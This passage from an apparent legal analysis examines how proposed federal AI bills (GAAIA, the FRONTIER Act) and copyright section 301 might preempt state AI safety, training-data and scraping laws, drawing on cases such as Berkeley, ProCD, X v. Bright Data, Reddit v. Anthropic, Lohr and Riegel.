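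That limit can be hard to apply. In 2019, Berkeley, California, banned natural gas pipes in most new buildings. The federal Energy Policy and Conservation Act preempts state and local rules "concerning" the energy use of appliances that meet federal standards. Berkeley's ordinance set no standard for any appliance, but a gas stove cannot burn gas in a building without pipes. In *California Restaurant Association v. City of Berkeley* (2023), the Ninth Circuit held that the federal act preempted the ordinance, because a rule that cuts an appliance's gas use to zero concerns its energy use.

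When the full court declined to rehear the case in January 2024, eight active judges dissented, arguing that Congress wanted uniform efficiency standards for manufacturers and did not mean to give anyone a right to a gas connection. The panel amended its opinion to limit the holding to building codes that ban gas piping from the meter onward, and Berkeley later agreed to repeal the ordinance. In 2025, two federal trial courts in New York declined to follow the decision and upheld similar laws there.

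If a county refuses to let a data center connect to enough power for a large training run, a developer could argue that the refusal is preempted because it determines which models a company can train there. The developer could rely on *Berkeley* if the preemption clause uses "concerning" or "relating to". The argument is much weaker under GAAIA's "specifically regulating", because the county would be regulating land and electricity.

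### Whether doubts favor the states

Judges have long applied a presumption against preemption to unclear preemption clauses. Under this rule, Congress does not displace traditional state powers unless it clearly says so. The Supreme Court set out the rule in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947). In *Altria Group v. Good* (2008), a cigarette advertising case, it said that when an express clause has more than one plausible reading, courts ordinarily choose the one that preempts less.

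*Puerto Rico v. Franklin California Tax-Free Trust* (2016) put that practice in doubt. Puerto Rico had passed a law that would let its indebted public utilities restructure their debts, even if some bondholders objected. The federal Bankruptcy Code expressly bars states from doing this, and the Court held 5–2 that the bar applied to Puerto Rico. Justice Thomas wrote that because the statute contained an express preemption clause, "we do not invoke any presumption against pre-emption" and look to the clause's plain wording.

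The Fifth, Eighth, Ninth and Tenth Circuits have taken that sentence at face value and dropped the presumption for express clauses. The Third Circuit kept it in *Shuker v. Smith & Nephew* (2018), a suit over a hip implant, reasoning that *Franklin* did not involve a subject that states have traditionally regulated. The disagreement can decide cases. Judge O'Scannlain, who sat on the three-judge Berkeley panel, wrote that he found preemption only because Ninth Circuit precedent kept him from applying the presumption.

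A challenge to SB 53 would probably reach the Ninth Circuit, where California could not count on the presumption against preemption. Even in a court that still applies the presumption, a challenger could argue that states have no tradition of regulating AI model training. California would answer that protecting people from mass casualties is among the most traditional state powers. The presumption also helps only when a clause has two plausible readings, as both House texts do.

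### GAAIA and "specifically regulating" development

Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the GAAIA discussion draft, would bar states from establishing, continuing in effect or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The bar would last three years unless Congress extended it. "Development" means what a developer does with a model before deployment, including choosing the training objectives, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it meets the safety or capability thresholds for release.

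Bullock notes that no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no firm precedent on its scope. He considers it narrower than "relating to" but broader than CAN-SPAM's "expressly regulates", and he expects courts to read it functionally, as in *National Meat*. On his reading, a state law would probably be preempted if its main effect was to regulate development, or if a company could realistically comply only by changing how it develops models.

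That would catch much more than the three frontier laws. Bullock thinks GAAIA would almost certainly preempt parts of Texas's AI statute, known as TRAIGA, which forbids developing a system intended to produce child sexual abuse material or illegal deepfakes. He puts three other measures in the same group:

- California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data;
- Colorado's SB 189, the replacement for its algorithmic discrimination act;
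- some of California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

He is less sure about state child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's. These laws apply to companies that operate chatbots, but to comply, those companies may have to change how a model is trained.

Others read the clause more narrowly. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that many state AI laws, including those on companion bots, would be unaffected, but that the three frontier laws and some other duties on developers could be preempted. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the clause as limited to laws that target model development. Bullock reports that a few commentators think it would reach only the frontier laws and others like them. He would welcome that result but doubts a court would accept it.

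The frontier-only reading is hard to reconcile with the text, since the draft covers "any" AI model. One sponsor's office apparently didn't read it that way either. *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act Proposing Federal Preemption* (Your AI Reference, 2026) relays a Roll Call report that a document from Trahan's office listed AB 2013 among the preempted laws.

The choice between a facial and a functional test is a closer question. The draft's findings support a facial test because they describe the draft's purpose as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting" model development, and a law can affect development without targeting it. CAN-SPAM similarly preserves state laws that are not "specific" to email. The meat, car emissions and appliance clauses that courts have read functionally all have broader wording, as Bullock acknowledges. But a purely facial test would let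 a state ban the sale of any model trained in a way it disliked, which is the maneuver the Court rejected in *National Meat*.

A court would probably stop that maneuver but spare laws that affect training only as a side effect. The two tests would then give the same answer for most of the laws on Bullock's list. Texas's ban names the development of AI systems, so it is preempted under either test. AB 2013 names developers and their training data, which makes it vulnerable even under a facial test. The choice of test matters most for the chatbot laws. The Future of Privacy Forum expects a law about how companies offer chatbots to be easier to preserve than one that requires changes in training or design. Much would depend on whether a company could comply without changing its training. A California slaughterhouse could comply with the sales ban only by changing its operations, but a chatbot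 company may be able to block harmful answers with a filter added after training.

The frontier laws would not necessarily be preempted as a whole, either. California's required safety framework covers risk thresholds and release decisions, which are very close to what the draft calls development. But an incident report about a model already on the market concerns events after deployment, which the draft leaves to the states.

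The duty to tell the state about risks from a model's internal use is harder to classify because the draft defines "deploy" in two ways. In its general definitions, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. Section 121's own definition requires only that the model be available for use. On that wording, a company that gives its own engineers a new model may already have deployed it, so a state duty about internal use would fall outside "development". The difference may be a drafting accident, but California would certainly make this argument.

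### The FRONTIER Act's three subjects

The sponsors narrowed the preemption during seven weeks of feedback on GAAIA, according to a press release reproduced by Capitol Releases. Section 9(a) of the FRONTIER Act, as published by the U.S. House of Representatives, lists three "Covered Subject Areas":

- **Transparency.** A developer's disclosure, to a state or anyone else, of how it manages catastrophic risks, how it tests for them, or what a model can do where that bears on such risks.
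- **Auditing and verification.** An outsider's assessment of the developer's catastrophic-risk practices or of its compliance with rules on those risks. This includes requirements to obtain a certification, registration or "other approval" in connection with developing or releasing a model.
- **Incident reporting.** A developer's reports to any government body about safety or security incidents involving an AI model, or about other events that bear on its potential for catastrophic harm.

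Section 9(b) then bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers "with respect to" those subjects. The Supreme Court has treated "with respect to" as a real limit. A federal trucking statute preempts state laws related to a carrier's services "with respect to the transportation of property". In *Dan's City Used Cars v. Pelkey* (2013), the Court unanimously let a man sue a towing company under state law for disposing of his car, because the towing was over by then. By the same reasoning, section 9(b) would preempt a state AI duty only if the duty concerns disclosure, auditing or reporting, and a loose connection with one of them should not be enough.

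The list covers the central duties of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, including published frameworks, reports on new models, summaries of internal risks, audits and incident reports. AB 2013 would probably survive, because a training-data summary written for copyright or privacy purposes is unrelated to catastrophic risk. Texas's ban on developing certain systems would probably survive too, because it requires no disclosure, audit or report.

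The incident-reporting subject is the broadest of the three. The bill defines "catastrophic risk" by reference to frontier models, which keeps transparency and auditing within frontier AI. But incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the model is a frontier model or the harm is catastrophic. A state rule that makes the developer of a diagnostic tool tell health officials when the tool misses tumors could fall within those words. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that drafting problems could extend the clause to laws on the safety of patients and consumers. The incident-reporting subject's heading, "Frontier AI Incident Reporting", supports a narrower reading, and courts do use headings to resolve doubts. Adding "frontier" before "AI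 model" would be safer than relying on the heading.

State registration is another unclear case. New York and Illinois require large developers to keep filings on their ownership and business up to date. Section 9(a) mentions registration only in describing outside assessments of catastrophic-risk compliance. A state could argue that a company's name and owners are unrelated to catastrophic risk, and that filing them is a formality, not a "substantive" obligation. A developer would reply that the states require the filing only because it trains frontier models, so the filing is a registration in connection with developing one.

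The timing also differs from the rail statute, which lets a state rule stand until a federal regulation covers its subject. ARI objects that the FRONTIER Act's preemption would take effect immediately and never expire, while the federal market for independent verifiers would take years to set up. Developers would also have up to a year after enactment to publish their first federal frameworks. If the clause reaches existing laws, California would have to stop enforcing its own framework duty before any federal one applied.

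### Whether "new" spares the existing state laws

A state can argue that section 9(b) does not reach existing laws. In ordinary English, a new obligation is one that did not exist before, so the clause would stop states from adding duties after the federal act passed but leave the old ones in place. When Congress wants to reach existing laws, it can say so. ERISA covers state laws that "may now or hereafter relate to" benefit plans, and GAAIA would have barred states from continuing a law "in effect". The FRONTIER Act omits such wording and adds "new".

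A developer could answer that "new" means additional to the duties in the federal act, no matter when the state adopted them. It could point out that the clause also bars states from enforcing such laws, though a state could reply that this refers to enforcing laws passed in defiance of the act. The developer's reading would also let a state duty identical to the federal one survive, because that duty would not be additional, which is an odd result if the aim is a single national system. The usual wordings for such a clause, including "in addition to or different from", are also much clearer than "new".

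The developer's best evidence is a summary, separate from the bill's text, in which Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the three state laws as the clause's targets. All three were already law when the sponsors introduced the bill, so if "new" meant "future", the clause would not preempt any of the laws it was written to displace. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, likewise announces a uniform national standard to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations".

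A court would probably give this evidence limited weight. The Supreme Court said in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that the remarks of a single legislator, "even the sponsor", are not controlling, and many judges now give such material even less weight than the Court did then. Congress would vote on the bill, not on a summary from one member's office. A committee report making the same point would help developers more, but judges who start from the text might still set it aside. Congress could also reasonably block new state rules while leaving existing ones in place, as it did with taxes in the Internet Tax Freedom Act.

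The state's reading is more natural, but the developer's better explains why the sponsors wrote the clause. Under *Altria*, a court that still applies the presumption against preemption should side with the state, because the state's reading preempts less. The Ninth Circuit, without the presumption, would have to decide from the text alone. The dispute is over one word, and the sponsors could settle it by stating a date or naming the three laws.

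Even if the state won, some existing duties could still be preempted. If Congress passed the act in mid-2027, SB 53 would have been in force for more than a year, but Illinois's audit duty, enacted in 2026, does not start until January 2028. A court would have to decide whether an obligation dates from its enactment or from when companies first have to comply. Any reporting rules that New York's financial regulator issued after the federal act passed would also look new, even though its authority to issue them predated the act.

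### Safeguards, halt orders and whistleblowers

Every subject in section 9(a) concerns information: publishing it, having an outsider check it, or reporting it to the government. The express clause doesn't cover state laws that require a developer to do something about the danger itself. It would therefore let a state require developers to encrypt their model weights, or forbid them to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, contained a prohibition of that kind and a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down fully. The express clause would permit the core of that bill, even though it would displace much of the milder law that Newsom signed.

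One of the bill's exceptions, for state rules on the use of AI systems, applies only if the state imposes no substantive obligations on developers over training or release. This condition limits the exception and does not expand the ban in section 9(b), though a developer could argue otherwise. Field and conflict preemption are more serious threats to state safeguards.

SB 53's penalty for breaking a published safety framework is harder to classify. Following a framework is different from disclosing it, so the duty to follow it could survive even if the duty to publish it did not. *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) offers some support. The Supreme Court let passengers sue over changes to a frequent-flyer program despite the broad airline clause, because the airline had taken on those obligations itself. But the airline made its promise voluntarily, while SB 53 requires developers to make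 theirs. California would have a better case against a company that broke commitments it had published voluntarily.

The express clause would also not preempt state orders to halt a dangerous model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it makes that procedure the "exclusive means" of doing so. However, the exclusivity provision applies to federal officers and agencies, including the President, and does not mention states. If a state required its own approval before any release, that requirement would fall under the words "other approval" in the auditing subject. A power to stop a model after finding a danger would not, unless the state made the developer submit to an outside test first.

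Whistleblower protections are also outside all three subjects. Incident reporting covers reports "by a developer", and an engineer who warns the state attorney general is not the developer. Duties to protect that engineer from retaliation and provide an anonymous internal channel are employment rules. ARI criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report a violation, so the state protections would be the main ones left.

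GAAIA is less clear on this point because it contains its own whistleblower section. State anti-retaliation laws should also survive section 121, because a ban on firing an employee does not specifically regulate how a company trains a model. However, the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan describes the draft as raising those laws to "nationwide standards", which might suggest that it replaces them. Losing the state laws would matter to employees. Bullock notes that GAAIA protects only people who report violations of federal law, and an engineer may discover a serious danger in a model whose developer has broken no law.

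## Copyright's test of equivalence and the courts' disagreement over it

The dispute over the word "new" in the FRONTIER Act is about when a state duty adds something to a federal one. Judges have faced a similar question in copyright law since 1978. Section 301 of the Copyright Act preempts state rights that are "equivalent" to a copyright owner's rights, so a state claim survives if it differs enough from a claim for copying. Courts disagree about how much it must differ. The disagreement now affects AI companies because websites are using state law to fight the copying of their content for training.

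### The two steps of section 301

Until 1978 the United States had two copyright systems. State law protected unpublished works, and federal law took over on publication. States could also protect works that federal law left out. In *Goldstein v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court let California punish people who copied sound recordings that had no federal copyright. The Copyright Act of 1976 replaced this arrangement with a single federal system. Federal protection now starts as soon as an author writes a work down or records it, and section 301 keeps states from running their own copyright systems alongside it.

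Section 301(a), as it stands in the U.S. Code (2018), displaces a state right only if two things are true:

1. **Subject matter.** The right concerns a fixed work of a kind that copyright covers, such as a text, an image, a recording or a computer program.
2. **Equivalence.** The right is equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, which are mainly to copy, adapt, distribute, perform and display the work.

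The first step also covers some works that have no copyright. The Justice Department's *Copyright Law -- Preemption Of State Law* quotes the House committee behind the 1976 act, which explained that a state cannot protect a work that is too unoriginal for federal copyright or has entered the public domain.

For the second step, most courts use the extra-element test, which compares what a plaintiff must prove under state law with what a copyright owner must prove. If copying or distributing the work is enough to win under state law, the two rights are equivalent. A state claim that requires something more survives only if the extra element changes the nature of the claim and doesn't just narrow it.

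In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1983), a state claim failed the test. *The Nation* had obtained the manuscript of former President Gerald Ford's unpublished memoir and printed parts of it. *Time* magazine, which had paid for the right to run excerpts first, then backed out of its deal with the publisher, Harper & Row. Harper & Row sued for copyright infringement and for interference with the *Time* contract under state law. The Second Circuit held that section 301 preempted the interference claim. Unlike infringement, that claim required proof that *The Nation* knew about the contract and meant to disrupt it. But those elements concerned only the defendant's state of mind, and the wrong was still unauthorized publication. The Supreme Court later reversed the judgment over fair use and did not decide the preemption question.

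Nine years later, in *Computer Associates v. Altai*, the same court allowed a state claim to proceed. A programmer had left Computer Associates for a competitor and used Computer Associates' code in the competitor's product. Computer Associates sued for theft of trade secrets as well as copyright infringement. This kind of trade secret claim requires a breach of confidence, whereas someone who copies a novel bought in a shop can infringe copyright without breaching any confidence. The court therefore held that section 301 does not bar such a claim, even when the secret was taken by copying a work.

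### Contracts that forbid copying

A contract can forbid the same copying that copyright forbids, or copying that copyright allows. If a website makes its visitors agree not to copy its pages and one of them does, the broken promise might be the extra element that lets the site's claim survive preemption, or the claim might be equivalent to a copyright claim.

The leading decision for the first view is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). ProCD had compiled thousands of telephone directories into a database and sold it to consumers under a license that prohibited commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and put the listings online for paying customers. ProCD could not rely on copyright, because telephone listings are facts, so it sued for breach of contract. Judge Frank Easterbrook, writing for the Seventh Circuit, ruled for ProCD. "A copyright is a right against the world," he wrote, while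 a contract generally binds only the people who made it. Someone who found the disk on the street, for example, would not be bound by the license. However, he declined to rule that anything labeled a contract escapes preemption under section 301.

Most appeals courts that have considered the question agree with him. In *Copyright and Copying Rights*, the law professor Rub (2023) traces the view to the Fifth Circuit and finds that the Eleventh and Federal Circuits have also adopted it, with the Fourth, Eighth and Ninth coming close. By 2023, courts had ruled more than 350 times since 1976 on whether contract claims were preempted. Federal appeals courts had held only three contracts preempted, one in the Sixth Circuit and two in the Second.

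The first of the Second Circuit's two decisions, *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering* (2019), involved a company that had adapted a supplier's software so that a rival supplier could finish the project. The second, *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), matters more for websites. Genius publishes song lyrics with permission from the copyright owners, and its terms of service prohibit visitors from copying the lyrics for commercial use. Genius alleged that Google was taking lyrics from its site and showing them in search results, so that users no longer needed to visit Genius. Google had its own permission from the copyright owners, and Genius could not sue for infringement because it did not own the lyrics. The Second Circuit held that Genius was using its contract claim to control reproduction and derivative use, which the Copyright Act already governs, and that section 301 therefore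 preempted the claim.

The Second Circuit does not treat a promise as enough of an extra element if it is only a promise not to copy. The court still enforces other promises about works. In *Forest Park Pictures v. Universal Television Network* (2012), it let the creators of an idea for a television series sue over an implied promise to pay them for using the idea, because copyright law gives no one a right to payment for an idea. The *ML Genius* panel also limited its ruling to the facts Genius had pleaded, in a passage quoted in Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Does That Song Go Again*.

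Rub thinks the Second Circuit ignores the word "equivalent" in the statute by asking only whether the contract restricts an act that copyright also restricts. A contract requires assent and something given in exchange, and the remedies for breaking one are usually weaker than those for infringement. He adds that contracts have always regulated copying, for example in confidentiality agreements and in terms that protect uncopyrightable databases. His argument is persuasive for a contract that two companies have negotiated, but less so for terms that a website applies to every visitor, because a promise required of the whole public starts to look like a right against the world.

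Genius asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Court invited the views of the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there. Rub, who calls the circuit split deep, reports that the Solicitor General's May 2023 brief faulted the Second Circuit's approach because it "sweep[s] too broadly". But the Solicitor General did not think the split had to be settled in this case and recommended against hearing it. Genius had relied on a "browsewrap" agreement, which a visitor supposedly accepts just by using the site, and the Solicitor General thought this raised separate complications. The Court declined the case on June 26, 2023, and has never interpreted section 301's equivalence test.

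Trial courts in New York have begun to apply the Second Circuit's view more widely. In *IBM v. Micro Focus*, one held that section 301 preempted a software license's ban on reverse engineering, according to Perkins Coie's *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage Restrictions on Content?*. The firm points out that this view could hurt AI companies as well as help them, because some prohibit customers from using a model's outputs to train a competing model. An AI company usually owns no copyright in those outputs, so if the prohibition is preempted, it may have no claim. The same company might therefore want the Second Circuit's rule when a website sues it and the Seventh Circuit's when a competitor trains on its outputs.

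### Laws that pass section 301 and still conflict with copyright

Section 301 is the Copyright Act's express preemption clause. A state law outside its scope can still be preempted under ordinary conflict preemption if it obstructs the Act's purposes.

Maryland enacted a law in 2021 to help public libraries, which complained that publishers charged them too much for e-books or refused to license them. Any publisher that offered an e-book to the public had to offer it to Maryland's libraries too, on "reasonable terms". The law took away part of an owner's right to refuse a license and gave nobody a right to stop others from copying, so it hardly resembled a copyright. The Association of American Publishers sued, and in *AAP v. Frosh* (2022) Judge Deborah Boardman held that the law conflicted with the Copyright Act. She reasoned that Congress gave authors and publishers the exclusive right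 to distribute their works, and a state cannot force them to share it. Maryland's good reasons for helping libraries did not change the result, because it was up to Congress to balance libraries' interests against those of copyright owners.

Courts do not always distinguish the two grounds. California once entitled artists to a 5 percent royalty whenever their work was resold in the state. That law, too, restricted what an owner could do with a work and created no new right against copying. In *Close v. Sotheby's* (2018), the Ninth Circuit still struck down most of it under section 301, because it altered the federal right of distribution. A state law that alters a federal right can therefore count as equivalent to it, at least in the Ninth Circuit.

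*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) applied conflict preemption to a website's terms. Bright Data collects data from websites automatically, which is known as scraping, and sells the data and the tools. X, formerly Twitter, sued it for breach of contract and several state-law torts. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed the complaint. He accepted that contract rights might not be equivalent to copyright but held that X's claims over scraping and selling data undermined the Copyright Act in three ways:

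- X's users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive license, so X has no right to exclude others from copying them. Its terms claimed that right anyway.
- The terms prohibited copying that might be fair use, which the Act allows without permission.
- They also locked up material that Congress left free for anyone to copy, such as user names and counts of likes.

X could have asked its users for exclusive rights, but Alsup noted that doing so would have endangered the legal protections platforms have as hosts of other people's content. He was also influenced by the scale of the terms, which X imposed on hundreds of millions of people without negotiation. He left an exception for claims that serve a state interest outside copyright, such as users' privacy, but found that X was "happy to allow" copying if someone paid for it.

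X filed a new complaint, and in November 2024 Alsup (2024) separated its claims over access to its computers from its claims over copying in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. X now alleged that scrapers opened fake accounts, evaded its limits and forced it to spend more than $100 million a year on extra servers. Those claims could proceed. The claims over scraped data could not, even for follower lists that nobody can copyright, because the Copyright Act can preempt state claims over material it does not protect. Alsup compared X to a historian whose manuscript collects quotations and facts. If a second historian copies only those, the first has no claim over the copying but may have one over how the second obtained the manuscript.

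Rub welcomed the May ruling in a guest post, *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, because it judged the terms by their effect on copyright policy rather than by their resemblance to a copyright. A website's lawyers can redraft a contract that failed for loose wording, but they cannot draft around federal law. Rub also expected challenges to the ruling. Alsup came close to treating fair use as a right rather than just a defense, and he relied on a Ninth Circuit decision in favor of the scraper hiQ, although LinkedIn later beat hiQ by enforcing its user agreement. No appeal had tested the ruling when X and Bright Data announced a settlement in principle, which MLex reported in *X Corp. nears settlement with Bright Data in US case over data-scraping* (2025). Other judges in the same district are free to disagree with the ruling.

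### *Reddit v. Anthropic*

Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court in June 2025, alleging that the company had scraped users' discussions without permission to train its Claude models. It brought five claims, all under California law. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims, which only federal courts can hear. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* reported that Anthropic saw "no qualitative difference" between Reddit's claims and copyright claims.

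On March 30, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to state court, according to an April 2026 alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. She found that Reddit's content was within the subject matter of copyright, so the first step was met. But she found an extra element in each claim, as summarized in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026):

| Reddit's claim | What the judge found beyond copying |
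|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The user agreement restricts methods of access and protects Reddit's infrastructure |
| Unjust enrichment | Anthropic allegedly bypassed technical safeguards |
| Trespass to chattels (interference with another's property, here its servers) | The same alleged bypassing |
| Interference with contract | Reddit owed its users duties to protect their privacy |
| Unfair competition | Among other things, Anthropic allegedly claimed to obey Reddit's instructions to automated visitors while ignoring them |

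The trespass claim is the easiest to defend, because interfering with a server is a different wrong from copying what is on it. The interference claim resembles the one that failed in *Harper & Row*, but Reddit tied its version to users' privacy, which copyright does not protect. The unjust enrichment claim is harder to defend, because a plaintiff can win it without proving that anyone evaded a safeguard. The judge therefore relied on Reddit's allegations to distinguish it from a copyright claim. A court that compared only the elements of the claims might have decided otherwise.

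The ruling decided which court should hear the case, not who should win. Anthropic can still argue in state court that Reddit's claims conflict with the Copyright Act, as X's did. Reddit sells access to its data to other AI companies, so Anthropic could quote Alsup's remark about a platform that is content with copying once it gets paid. Reddit would answer that its claims also concern privacy and the burden on its servers, interests that Alsup was willing to protect.

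### Arkansas's ownership law and California's training-data law

Section 301 applies directly to state AI statutes that create rights in works. Under a 2025 Arkansas law, whoever prompts a generative AI tool owns the output, unless it infringes someone's existing rights. The law also gives employers ownership of what their employees generate at work, and gives whoever trains a model on lawfully acquired data ownership of the model. Mayer Brown's *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that the law provides no remedies and that similar bills in Iowa died in committee this year.

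The federal Copyright Office does not register works made entirely by AI, because it requires a human author. The Supreme Court left that position in place this spring when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Arkansas could argue that a work without a human author is not a "work of authorship", which would put it outside section 301 and leave states free to protect it, as they once protected sound recordings. Mayer Brown thinks this argument might succeed. The committee's 1976 explanation points the other way, since a machine-written poem is still a text, and it lacks federal copyright because it fails a federal requirement.

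Whether section 301 preempts the Arkansas statute may depend on how a court uses the word "owner". If a user sues a stranger for copying an AI-generated image from a website, ownership is equivalent to a copyright, and section 301 should preempt the claim. If the user and the AI company disagree about which of them may sell the image, the statute only settles a question between two parties, much as a contract would. State-law ownership of a trained model is safer from preemption when the dispute is over a stolen copy of the weights, because the theft is a wrong in itself.

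California's AB 2013, the training-data law that GAAIA would probably have displaced, raises less difficulty. It requires developers to disclose, in a published summary, whether their training data contains copyrighted material. The law gives nobody a right to stop copying, and a developer violates it by failing to publish the summary, whether or not the training infringed anything. The Ninth Circuit upheld a comparable duty in *Anderson v. Nidorf* (1994), where the extra element was the seller's failure to disclose who had manufactured the recordings, which California law made a crime.

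AB 2013 would be in more danger of preemption if it made developers publish their training data instead of a summary. In *College Entrance Examination Board v. Pataki* (1995), a federal trial court in New York issued a preliminary injunction against parts of a state law that made testing companies disclose the questions on their copyrighted exams. A summary discloses none of the works, so xAI's challenge to AB 2013 relies on the Constitution, not section 301. In May 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn a judge's refusal to block the law (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*).

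### If Congress barred "equivalent" AI duties

No federal AI bill uses section 301's wording, but a drafter might borrow it. Suppose Congress required frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to a federal office within 72 hours, and barred states from imposing any "equivalent" duty. A state that wanted to keep its own rule would look for an extra element in it that the federal duties lack.

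A shorter deadline would probably not save a state reporting duty from preemption. If a state requires the same report within 24 hours, the developer still reports the same facts about the same event. Like the intent requirement in *Harper & Row*, the deadline changes how much the law demands, not the kind of thing it demands. California's longer deadline of 15 days would fail for the same reason. A state's best argument would concern the emergency reports that all three frontier laws require within 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent. The state could argue that these reports serve a different function because they are meant to bring help from police and hospitals, while incident reports are filed for regulators to study. Because that argument relies on purpose, it would be more likely to persuade a judge who follows *Bright Data* than one who only compares elements.

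A state penalty for missing the federal deadline would also be preempted. In *Crow v. Wainwright* (1983), Florida had convicted a man of dealing in stolen property for selling bootleg tapes. The Eleventh Circuit held that section 301 barred the prosecution, even though the state had to prove criminal intent, which a copyright owner suing for infringement does not. The punishment was harsher, but the forbidden act was still distributing a work without permission. Under that reasoning, New York could not save a duplicate reporting rule by attaching a $3 million fine. A penalty for lying in the report is different because it punishes deception, which is a separate wrong from failing to report.

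An outside audit requirement has the best chance of surviving, as long as the federal law has none. The developer must hire an independent assessor and open its records, which are different acts from publishing a framework or filing a report. A court that followed the Second Circuit's reasoning might still look at the audit's purpose. If the auditor only checked whether the developer had published the federal framework and filed the federal reports, the court could treat the audit as a way to enforce federal duties. An audit of whether the company's safeguards work would be harder to dismiss on that ground. Illinois's audit is also weaker because it measures compliance with Illinois's own requirements. If those requirements were preempted as equivalent to federal ones, the auditor would have little left to check.

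If the federal law included an audit, as the FRONTIER Act does, a state audit of the same practices would be equivalent, no matter how much more thorough it was. The state would have to impose a different kind of duty, such as a minimum level of security for model weights.

This exercise shows how an equivalence clause sorts state laws, but the comparison with copyright is imperfect. Section 301 displaces rights that one private party enforces against another, while the main duties in the frontier laws are owed to the state and the public, and only the attorney general can sue over them. A copyright judge can also compare the elements of a claim with the short list of exclusive rights in the Copyright Act. A judge comparing regulatory duties would have a less definite baseline, particularly for safety frameworks, because each developer decides much of what its own framework contains. Companies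 might write very different documents under two laws that both require "a framework", so the laws might be equivalent for some companies and not for others.

The states also could not use the argument that won in *ProCD*. In most circuits, section 301 does not preempt a contract because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. SB 53 binds every developer that meets its definitions, whether or not it agrees, so in this respect it is more like a copyright than a contract. The circuit split therefore matters more for the terms that websites and AI companies write for their users than for a state's safety rules. *ProCD* would help a state only where it obtained a safety commitment by agreement, for example when buying AI services for its agencies.

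Section 301 also has a different purpose from most safety statutes. Copyright gives authors a limited set of rights and leaves the public free to do the rest, so a state that adds protection can upset the balance, as Alsup found. A federal incident-reporting rule does not normally imply that the public benefits when companies report less. Congress could decide otherwise, but the statute's text or design would have to make that clear.

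An equivalence clause would be an odd choice for a Congress that wanted one national rulebook. It removes state duties that duplicate federal law, which are the easiest for a developer to obey, and leaves in place those unlike anything in the federal statute. The preemption clauses for medical devices and pesticides do almost the opposite, barring state requirements that differ from the federal ones.

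## State duties that match, exceed or differ from the federal one

The preemption clauses for medical devices and pesticides apply to state rules that are "different from" or "in addition to" federal requirements, so they don't preempt a state rule that demands the same thing as the federal one. Lawyers call such a rule a parallel requirement.

Suppose the Ladder Act barred states from imposing labeling requirements in addition to or different from its own. A state could not require a warning about power lines, because the Act requires only a label stating the maximum load. But the state could fine a seller whose ladders had no load label, because that seller would be breaking the federal rule too.

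Most disputes are about what the federal requirement is. Congress may set a general standard, such as adequate warnings, and an agency may decide what that standard means for one product. A state law that also requires adequate warnings matches the general standard, but if the court compares it with the agency's decision instead, any warning the agency did not require adds to the federal requirement.

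### Medical devices and the depth of federal review

Since 1976, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has normally had to find a new high-risk medical device safe and effective before a company can sell it. This review is called premarket approval. Congress also allowed a shorter route for devices substantially equivalent to one sold before the 1976 law passed.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let all of Lora Lohr's Florida-law claims proceed against Medtronic, the maker of a pacemaker that failed in 1990 and left her needing emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its shorter review, which took an average of 20 hours, compared with about 1,200 for premarket approval. It had checked only whether the pacemaker resembled an older device, so it had set no safety requirement for the design that Florida law could differ from. Medtronic also relied on federal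 manufacturing and labeling rules, but these applied to nearly every device, and five of the nine justices found them too general to preempt Lohr's claims.

The Court added that a state may award damages when a company breaks a state duty that parallels a federal one. Damages give the company another reason to obey the requirement it already has, so they do not count as a new requirement.

Medtronic won under the same clause twelve years later, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A doctor had inflated one of its balloon catheters beyond the limit on the label, and it burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, so Medtronic had to make it almost exactly as the FDA had approved it. The Court ruled 8–1 that the approval imposed federal requirements specific to that catheter. A New York jury verdict that the design was unsafe would in effect require a different one. Patients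 can still sue over a device that departs from what the FDA approved, because the state duty then parallels the federal one.

### Pesticide labels before 2026

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires companies to register each pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviews the label. The act prohibits "misbranding", which includes making false statements and omitting a necessary warning. It also bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.

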